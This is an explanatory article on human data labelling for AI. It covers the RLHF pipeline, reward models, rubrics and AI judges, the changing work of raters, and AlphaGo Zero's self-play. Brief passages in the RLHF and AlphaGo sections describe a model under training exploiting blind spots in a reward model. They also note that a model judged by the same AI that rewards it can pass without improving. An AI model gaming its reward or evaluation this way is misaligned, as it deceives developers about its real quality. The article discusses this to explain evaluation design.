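# Human Data Labelling for AI: Whether Human Raters Remain Necessary as Systems Approach General Capability

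## How human ratings train and test an AI system

Human data labelling means attaching people's judgements to data, either to train an AI system or to test how well it has learned. The people who label, compare, score or correct the data are called human raters. For years, raters mostly named the objects in photographs. Today many judge the answers of language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and some write down in advance what a good answer must contain.

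AI models can now do much of this judging. Researchers disagree about how much of it still needs people as systems approach general capability, the ability to do most intellectual tasks about as well as skilled people. Part of the disagreement comes from treating jobs that have little in common as one: writing an example answer, choosing between two answers, setting the criteria, and checking a finished system before release.

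### One prompt, from raw text to release

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models' answers. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

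The first stage of training, called pretraining, does not involve human raters. The model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) more probable given the tokens before it. This does not specifically train the model to answer questions. On a quiz page, for example, a question is often followed by another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give this mismatch between predicting text and following instructions as the reason for their work at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they retrained on human judgements. InstructGPT is long obsolete as a product, but Liu and colleagues still present its sequence of training stages as the standard one.

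Human raters first contribute by writing demonstrations. A rater receives a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant would give, and the developers train the model to imitate it. InstructGPT's demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. Writing a demonstration is quick for the president question but slow and expensive for most prompts. Liu and colleagues also point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct response. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing the ideal one.

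In the next stage, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or six from four answers and 36 from nine. They did this for about 33,000 prompts and used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r, that predicts how people would rate the answer.

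The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would pick the Ramaphosa answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written demonstrations.

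Training the reward model means finding scores that fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to what the rater actually chose. In the example, a rater who picks Ramaphosa costs the reward model 0.31, and one who picks Zuma costs it 1.31. Over many pairs the parameters shift to bring the total down. (On a plain question of fact, a gap of 1 is surely too small, and further comparisons would widen it.)

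The score predicts raters' preferences, so it measures truth only so far as raters notice and reward truth. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and they make no claim about human values in general. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by raters whose data they had been trained on, and about 70% of those made by other raters.

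The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts for this step, without human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole process, from the comparisons to this last step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although in this step the human feedback reaches the model only through the reward model's scores.

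That distance has a cost. A reward model has blind spots, and a model under training can find them. If raters liked the caution about outdated information, unrestrained training might attach the same caution to every answer, including a recipe. Developers therefore subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

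With β at 0.1, an answer whose probability has risen tenfold loses about 0.23 points. This penalty slows the drift, but it applies to real improvements and exploits alike. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimization, still need the comparisons but use them to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

In the last step, testing, Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up information. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT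 at about the same rate.

### Where a reward can come from

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each answer, and the procedure is the same whatever produces the score. In RLHF, the score ultimately comes from human ratings. It can also come from an AI judge, a model that scores or compares outputs, usually by following written instructions. When these scores are used to train another model, researchers call them AI feedback. A third source is a checker, such as a unit test, a proof checker or the rules of a game, which scores an output without anyone having to judge that output. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which exact matching against a stored answer replaces human preferences when the answer is a number or a short phrase, and a model grades long answers against a list of criteria.

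The question of who is president of South Africa could be graded by an automatic checker, an AI judge or a human rater. A checker would look for "Cyril Ramaphosa" in the answer. It costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by fatigue, but it would pass an answer that gives the right name followed by three false statements about him. It would also mark answers wrongly once a new president took office, unless someone updated the stored name. An AI judge can assess the whole answer, but its own training data may contain the same outdated name. A human rater can look up the facts, but this costs several minutes' pay.

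Most requests have no stored answer to compare a response with, which limits how it can be graded. Open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a short story about a bear at the beach, made up about 57% of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, and classification and question answering made up about 18%.

### Rubrics

For such prompts, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to score an output. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat rubrics and constitutions as the same kind of object at different levels of generality: a constitution is a set of principles meant for every prompt, while a rubric applies to one prompt or to one field, such as medicine.

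The arithmetic is simple. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), each criterion carries a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. An AI judge decides yes or no on each criterion separately. The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the highest positive total it could have reached. Here is an invented rubric for the president question, applied to both answers:

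| Criterion | Weight | Zuma answer | Ramaphosa answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the sitting president | +5 | no | yes |
| Indicates how current the information is | +2 | no | yes |
| Leaves out advice the user did not ask for | +1 | yes | no |
| Presents a former president as the present one | −4 | yes | no |
| Score | | −3/8 = −0.38 | 7/8 = 0.88 |

The left-hand columns contain the expert's judgement, such as the decision that a wrong name is a serious fault and unwanted advice a trivial one. The judge then only has to answer narrow questions, which it can do for thousands of outputs that the expert never sees. Brendan Foody is chief executive of Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work and profits from the demand for it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he compared a poet writing the criteria for a good poem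 to an English professor writing them for a student essay.

An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used a small amount of expert work to train a model. Its 402 prompts had an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, or roughly 3,000 in all. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning against these criteria cost about $12 in judging fees. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the model kept failing some of those on content and fact. Although the run was small, it illustrates how a rubric score can rise mainly through gains on the easy criteria.

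Rubrics also have to suit the judge. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for writing long research reports. Its developers first included a middle verdict of "partially satisfied", worth half a point, but dropped it because AI judges agreed less in that category, both with one another and with human experts. They also observed that matching the experts' verdicts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the strength of the judge. If this holds beyond their own reports, a better judge model will not make up for a poor rubric.

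Adding up points may be a crude way to combine the verdicts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the pattern of yeses and noes as evidence about an answer's overall quality. They borrow a model from educational testing, where some questions are better measures of a student's ability than others. Across four sets of tasks, their method beat a standard training algorithm by 1.7 points, with larger gains on the hard criteria. They trained only one small model, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a large one.

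A model can also write the rubric. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific prompt and labelled them Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Rubrics by human experts were scarce, so the models worked from reference answers already in the datasets, and these answers were the only source of outside expertise.

### From tagging clouds to writing criteria

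The rater's task has changed a good deal. Krista Pawloski recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that she began in 2008 by tagging photographs with keywords. A picture of a cloud would also get "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". Later jobs included helping an AI system spot brick kilns in satellite images. Other raters drew boxes around cars and pedestrians. Almost anyone could draw these boxes, and two careful people would usually draw much the same one.

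Pawloski worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that closed permanently on September 30, 2026. It had paid people a few cents per task to do things computers could not, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The article also cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of the workers were using AI to complete the tasks. Labels sold as human may therefore already be AI feedback.

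Language model projects used smaller and better-educated teams. For *WebGPT* (2021), which answered questions using a web browser, 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, wrote demonstrations and compared answers. They earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per task. Five of them supplied about half the data, so their judgement strongly influenced what the system learned about good answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, their ability to spot harmful outputs.

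By 2026 a good part of the work was setting tasks and standards. Mercor, for example, listed a job titled *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*. In an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes typing rubrics into a spreadsheet-like database and queuing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Seven different projects hired and dismissed Fowler between February and April. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) reproduces a recruiting email that Mercor sent him in November, which describes people who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output. CBS News found AI developers looking for everyone from Hollywood screenwriters to hiking enthusiasts. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* observes that many advertisements in effect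 describe an editor's job of deciding whether a text is accurate, clear and natural. Good editors can disagree about this in a way that people drawing a box around a car in an image do not.

### Training labels and test labels

Any of these judgements can serve as a training label, which changes the model, or as a test label, which only measures it. The work may look the same to the rater in either case. When the aim is to measure a judge's accuracy, the label that the tester treats as correct is called the reference label. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that human ratings are used in reward models, the classifiers that filter unsafe content, and the benchmarks that compare finished systems. In their study, three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 model answers to mental-health prompts on eight factors. A developer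 could use ratings like those for training or testing, but testing a model on the same items it was trained on would measure little more than its memory of them.

The right label can differ between training and evaluation. When a user asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

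The need for human training labels could also end well before the need for human test labels. Training can succeed with many bad labels. InstructGPT, for example, improved even though its raters disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time. A developer might replace every human comparison with an AI judge's score and get a better model. But to know that the model is better, the developer needs a measurement that does not share the judge's mistakes. If one judge supplies both the reward and the test score, a model that has learned to score highly with that judge will pass whether or not it is better. The test score must therefore come from a different source than the reward, though that source can be a checker, where one exists, instead of a person.

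The *Autorubric* experiment ran into this difficulty on a small scale. To test whether the gains depended on the judge that had supplied the rewards, the experimenters generated new answers from the model before and after training and had a different AI model grade them. The result was in the same direction as the first, but they called it inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed. Having both judges grade the same answers would have removed that confusion, but the judges might still have shared a mistake. A few hundred human test labels on those answers could have helped to determine whether they did.

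## What it means to say human raters are necessary

In the *Autorubric* experiment, a few hundred human labels would have served as a check on two AI judges. Raters do other jobs too. A rating can supply:

- a measurement of a fact that holds whatever the rater thinks (is this sum right?)
- a report of the rater's own preference (which reply do you like?)
- a decision about which standard applies (how blunt should medical advice be?)
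- an independent check on another judge, human or AI

Coyne (2026) makes similar distinctions in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may give evidence, exercise authority on the public's behalf, or extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The evidence can concern a plain fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's views, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. For plain facts, a developer should look for expertise and can take agreement between raters as a good sign. For a community's views, the developer needs a representative group, and disagreement within the group is part of the finding. Raters who exercise authority matter because of who they are, regardless of what they know.

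Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. OpenAI screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Because these raters already stand in for the researchers, replacing them with an AI judge that follows the same instructions raises few questions beyond accuracy and cost, far fewer than replacing a representative group of citizens would.

### Toxic comments and medical scans

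Raters can interpret a question like "Is this comment toxic?" in several ways. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed about 74% of the time, for a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time, for a kappa of 0.78. The third group got only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no more than the first.

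The detailed guidelines turned a report of personal feeling into something close to a measurement. But the researchers still had to decide what counts as hateful when they wrote the guidelines, and another team could have written different ones and got equally good agreement on different labels.

Developers who want judgments about whether something breaks a rule should probably ask raters for those judgments directly, rather than have raters report only the facts and let a program apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared the two methods using invented codes for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Each code banned three features. For every item, 20 people said which features were present, without seeing the rule, and 20 others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. People were less likely to find a violation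 when asked about one directly, although the rule depended only on the features. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for comments and clothing, and about 20 for meals and pets. Models trained on the feature labels then found too many violations. The effect on individual comments was mostly small, with only 3.5% of them showing a statistically significant difference.

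Someone must also decide whose verdicts count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. The paper's system predicts how each rater would label a comment and lets a moderator choose the make-up of the "jury" whose predicted votes decide. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The moderators would still have had to decide which jury to pick even if the system had predicted each juror's vote more accurately.

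Raters sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to their values. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists unclear instructions, defective text and randomness alongside differences between raters. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset of toxic comments in context, sorts a limited subset of its raters' disagreements by hand into errors, cases where both answers were correct, and cases that followed from an earlier disagreement. Without this kind of review, a developer cannot tell whether a rater who disagrees holds a different view or made a mistake. The work was slow, which may be why few projects do it.

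Diagnosing a tumour from a scan seems much more like pure measurement. The patient has a tumour or doesn't, and a biopsy or the later course of the illness can show which. The radiologist's label is an imperfect substitute for that fact. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) cites an error rate of about 3 to 5% for practising radiologists. With enough records of what later happened to patients, a developer might train and test a system without using any radiologist's reading.

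A doctor who marks a faint shadow as "suspicious" is also deciding how many needless biopsies are worth one early catch. Outcome records can help by showing how often such shadows turn out to be cancer, but they don't show how to weigh a missed tumour against a frightening false alarm. Patients may disagree about that, so their reported preferences matter too. A second radiologist's reading is a useful check on the first only if the second radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the first one's. Even then, two people with the same training may miss the same thing, and AI judges may have the same problem.

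### Three senses of "necessary"

"Necessary" can mean that human raters are cheaper than the alternatives today, which a price comparison can settle. It can also mean that developers will need them in practice for the foreseeable future, which is a forecast about technology and institutions. Or it can mean that nothing could replace them even in principle, which needs an argument that would still hold if a machine rater made no mistakes.

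People who disagree about whether human raters are necessary often mean different things by "necessary", so both sides can be correct. Coyne reports early findings that AI rankings do about as well as human ones on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. This is good evidence against the first claim, but it is irrelevant to whether a company may decide alone how its chatbot should handle a disputed election. Coyne thinks that decision calls for democratic input.

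Sometimes the mismatch occurs within a single argument. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on paid online labelling, argues that there will "always be a role for humans" in AI pipelines because models trained on AI labels could lose variety, decline in quality and reinforce existing biases. These are serious practical problems, and they support the claim that people will be needed for some time. They don't show that people will always be needed, because better training methods might fix all of them.

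The opposite mistake is to assume that if human raters are necessary in principle, many will be employed. Suppose only the public can legitimately decide how blunt medical advice should be. A representative group of a few hundred people might decide this in a weekend, and an AI judge could then apply their answer to millions of replies.

Whether human raters are necessary in the strongest sense depends on which of the four functions they serve. People seem replaceable in principle as a source of facts about the outside world, since a better instrument could supply them. Only the person who has a preference can report it, though a good prediction of that report might serve a developer nearly as well. Whether it would is part of the argument about safety. An independent check doesn't have to come from a person, provided that its errors are separate enough from those of the judge being tested.

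Decisions about standards are the best candidates for work that requires human raters, but the case for them rests on a moral view about who is entitled to decide. In Coyne's view, the company that makes a chatbot should largely decide its tone, partly because it owns the product, while a representative group should decide questions of political controversy. Measurements of how accurately people or machines judge will not persuade someone who rejects those premises.

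### Rating, auditing, writing the rules, deciding on release

People can rate every item, audit a sample of an AI judge's ratings, write the principles or rubric the judge applies, or decide whether to release the finished system. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* describes part of this range as a shift from annotator to auditor and eventually to observer, at which point the AI also does the checking.

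Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used AI labels in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* to study how researchers evaluate computer-generated text. They wrote the questions, and three language models answered them for 14,171 conference papers. People then labelled 110 of the papers, under 1% of the total, as the main check. The final AI labels matched the human ones 90% of the time on whether a paper had used human evaluation. Two people matched each other 92% of the time, so having people read every paper would have added little accuracy on that question.

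The AI pipeline did worse when the team checked how well it extracted each paper's detailed comparisons between AI judges and people. Human readers found an average of about 14 such data points per paper, while the pipeline found about four, mostly because converting the papers to plain text had destroyed the tables. The audit showed the researchers that they still needed people to read everything for that analysis, so they went back to human labels.

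Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges outputs against written principles, removes people from the ranking of answers, but people still choose the principles. That choice arguably matters more than any single rating did, since it affects every answer. Coyne also describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles, so more people help choose them while AI does all the rating. Coyne sees a reason to keep the developer responsible for releasing a system, which is that somebody should answer for the harm it does. Even if a developer automated every rating, it would still have a duty to the public to name the person who approved the release.

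Human raters can do less work at one level without doing less at another. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* predicts that auditing will grow as annotation shrinks, and warns that a yes-or-no check on an AI label can take longer than it seems. The work can also disappear instead of moving to another level. Yang and colleagues found that 46% of the 2025 text-generation papers they analysed used an AI judge, up from under 1% before 2023. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared the AI judge with human evaluation. By those figures, roughly two in three papers that used an AI judge reported no such audit.

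### A bet on human labelling

Schaekermann, Homan and two colleagues (2020) tried to make the general question testable by publishing a bet in *The AI Bookie*, a column in AI Magazine. The bet was that the share of machine-learning papers using human-labelled data would be lower in 2025 than in 2020. It covered AAAI, NeurIPS and The Web Conference. A paper would count if it used such data for either training or evaluation.

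Mike Schaekermann and Christopher Homan bet that reliance on human raters would fall. They expected wearable sensors to record directly what doctors now estimate, and medical researchers to train on patients' later health instead of on doctors' conflicting readings. They also thought that people drawn to the mathematics of learning algorithms often lack the temperament for collecting labels and would choose more convenient data. Many valuable problems, such as fast weather forecasting, are also beyond human judgement.

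Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh disagreed and predicted that demand for human labels would rise. They pointed out that search engines' need for deliberate human labels had kept growing even though they already had abundant click data. They expected more demand for detecting subjective qualities such as toxicity, for systems that could explain themselves to people, and for work across disciplines. They also thought people would always be needed to help uncover biases in found data, such as records of past hiring decisions.

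The two sides were largely talking about different functions of a rating. Most examples of a falling need for human raters concern facts about things like heart trouble or rain, while most examples of a rising need concern preferences and standards. Both sides could be right about their own examples, in which case the result would depend on which kind of problem researchers happened to publish on.

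The procedure was to draw 60 papers at random from each conference each year, or 180 in all. One bettor from each side would answer whether a given paper used human-labelled data. If they disagreed they would discuss it, the column's editors would adjudicate, and papers without a consensus would drop out. The bettors would then compare 2020 with 2025 using a one-sided two-proportions z-test:

z = (a − b) / √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n))

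Here a and b are the shares of "yes" papers in 2020 and 2025, m and n are the numbers of papers, and p is the share for both years combined. At the 5% level, the side betting on a fall wins if z exceeds about 1.645. Suppose 126 of 180 papers (70%) used human labels in 2020. For that side to win, at most 111 of 180 papers could use them in 2025, a drop of more than eight points. If the true share fell from 70% to 65%, that side would win only about one time in four. Aroyo and Paritosh, who predicted a rise, would also win if nothing changed, so their winning would be weak evidence for their forecast.

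The bettors had more trouble than they expected deciding what to count as human labeling. They started with researchers or crowd workers attaching labels to data, then noticed that people also produce labels without knowing it, by solving reCAPTCHA puzzles or by clicking and scrolling. Hypertension made them doubt that medical diagnosis was a clear case of human judgement, because the diagnosis follows almost mechanically from a blood pressure reading, which a drugstore kiosk can take instead of a person. Schaekermann and colleagues concluded that "human labeling" was hard to define and that counting papers was the best way to decide a winner.

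Anyone counting the papers that use human labels must decide what qualifies as one. Geiger and colleagues faced the same hypertension case in their study of 200 papers from 2013 to 2018. They counted a doctor's diagnosis as a human label, but not a script that applied a threshold to recorded blood pressures. Before discussion, all their readers agreed on whether the labels came from human judgement for only 37.5% of papers. This figure overstates how hard the concept is to apply, because most disagreements in the project arose when someone had overlooked a passage. They eventually judged that 73% of the papers presenting a new classifier used human labels, but for 28% of the classifier papers they inferred this from context because the text never said so.

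Reporting has improved since then, but Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, still found that many of the 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 they reviewed left out how the raters were trained or how the researchers resolved disagreements. A yes-or-no count also misses how much a paper relies on human labels, because a paper that trains on a million of them counts the same as one that uses a hundred to audit an AI judge. A wholesale move from rating to auditing could therefore leave the result unchanged.

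No settlement of the bet appears to have been published. *Betting on bets*, a 2021 follow-up by Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, discussed how the bet came about, but it was published well before the bet was due. In July 2026, the column's index on the website of AAAI, the association behind the magazine, still listed no result.

Surveys of other conferences give indirect evidence, but only about evaluation. In the text-generation papers that Yang and colleagues studied, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. With 180 papers a year, a fall of that size would give a z of about 1.5, which is too small for the side that predicted a fall to win.

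The choice of denominator matters even more. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, counted computational-linguistics papers that studied the generation of longer texts and used human evaluation. Their yearly totals nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025. As a share of all papers on generating longer texts, these papers fell from 61% to 43%, but as a share of all papers at the conferences, they rose slightly, from 19% to 22%.

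## What AlphaZero's self-play shows about removing human judgement

AI systems have become stronger than any person at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without learning from human games or ratings. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, which did this for Go in 2017, and AlphaZero, which did it for all three games soon afterwards. Both learned through self-play, which means training on games or tasks in which the system's opponent, partner or task-setter is a copy of itself.

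Some people immediately drew a general lesson. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the work suggested that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. If that were true of every task and not just Go, human raters would be needed only temporarily, and might even limit how well systems perform.

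Game programs used to contain a lot of human judgement. A conventional chess engine scores a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, a structure close to that of a rubric. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that grandmasters helped to design those features and programmers tuned the weights partly by hand. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 also used hand-made features and began by learning to predict the moves of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero did neither.

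### How the programs learn

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

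Before each move, the program looks ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used 1,600 simulated lines of play per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each line starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average of v over the positions that earlier lines reached through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier lines that included it, N_total is the sum of N over all available moves, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have a high probability from the network or good results in earlier lines. The term containing P shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the search soon stops trying a move that keeps leading to bad positions.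 When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path.

The search then converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π. Suppose the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of the 1,600 lines searched, 400 went through A, 1,120 through B and 80 through C. Then π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network gave A the highest probability, but looking ahead has shown that B is better. Early in a game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to π so that games differ. Later, it plays the most visited move.

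Both sides play this way until the game ends and the program counts the score. The outcome, z, is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position in the game now comes with the π that the search produced there and the z that followed, and training adjusts the network to minimise

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search preferred. The third penalises large values of the network's weights, θ, which helps stop the network from memorising its games. The c in this term is a different constant. In the example, if v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is about 1.09, and would fall to its minimum, about 0.75, if p matched π exactly.

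The network learns to guess the result of a 1,600-line search without searching, and the next search starts from that better guess. Paul Christiano has compared this loop to a proposal for strengthening human oversight step by step. Search remains important even at the end of training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

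Like the reward model in RLHF, v steers the system towards whatever it scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out that if AlphaGo Zero's network overrates some bad positions, the search will look for ways to reach them. But the program then has to play on from those positions, and the results correct the estimate. An RLHF run has no such correction built in, so if the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, the error remains until someone collects new ratings.

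### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and covered 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48.

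That score partly reflects AlphaGo Zero's better network, so it doesn't isolate the value of human data. When the researchers compared network designs on identical training data, the newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used hand-made features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11.

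The comparison that bears most directly on human rating used a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained to imitate moves from an online Go server. It was better at predicting people. On a separate set of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the move actually played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. But it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. (Which of them better predicted the winners of professional games is unclear. The paper's text favours the human-trained network, while its table of errors favours the self-play one.)

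In Go, the stronger player is clearly better, but a reward model is usually meant only to predict people's judgements. If it predicted them less well because it had found something "stronger", it would be failing. The exception is when a rating stands in for a fact. If raters are judging whether a dose of medicine is correct, a system that disagrees with them and is right more often does what its developers wanted. AlphaGo Zero's success is good evidence that machines can surpass human judgement of this kind, at least where there is an independent way to check who was right.

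AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports its results against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and against AlphaGo Zero in Go. AlphaZero won 155 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. It also rediscovered the common human chess openings without having seen a human game.

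Training AlphaZero took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 chips generating the games. A system can learn this way only if it can feasibly practise millions of times.

AlphaZero was also general only in a limited sense. The same algorithm learned all three games, but it trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, observes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The learning procedure carried over between games, but someone still had to give it each new one.

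### What people still supplied

DeepMind's researchers were fairly careful about this. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge built into the program, which is what anyone moving the method to another game would have to replace. Combined with the later work on AlphaZero, the list looks like this:

| Human contribution | AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
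| Records of expert games | yes | no | no |
| Hand-made features for judging positions | yes | no | no |
| Knowledge that a rotated Go board is equivalent | yes | yes | no |
| Rules and an exact simulator | yes | yes | yes |
| Definition of winning | yes | yes | yes |
| Choice of game | yes | yes | yes |

The simulator is easy to overlook because a board game's rules provide it. The rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so AlphaGo Zero could look 20 moves ahead without being wrong about what a move does. Nobody has an exact simulator of a patient who reads medical advice and then decides whether to follow it. A developer can model such a patient, but then someone has to check the model against real patients.

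Even the definition of winning took some work. People playing Go normally stop once both can see whose stones are dead, and then agree on the score. A program starting from random moves can't take part in that agreement, and Silver and colleagues note that human scoring methods are not well defined for a game that ends before the boundaries are settled. During training they used Tromp-Taylor rules instead, which give every final position a definite score. In other words, they swapped a human convention for a checker. For Go the two nearly always agree. (When they don't, the difference can decide a game, as a later attack on another Go program showed.)

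The claim to superhuman strength also relied on games against people, even though no human judgement of any move went into training. Elo ratings come from match results, and a scale based only on games between versions of one program would have exaggerated their strength. Silver and colleagues therefore included the matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui to tie the scale to human play.

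AlphaGo Zero replaced human measurements of a fact, which is how likely a position is to lead to a win. It did not replace human preferences, because people had already settled what counts as a win in Go. There is no such standard for a short story about a bear at the beach, so two copies of a language model could exchange stories indefinitely without establishing which was better.

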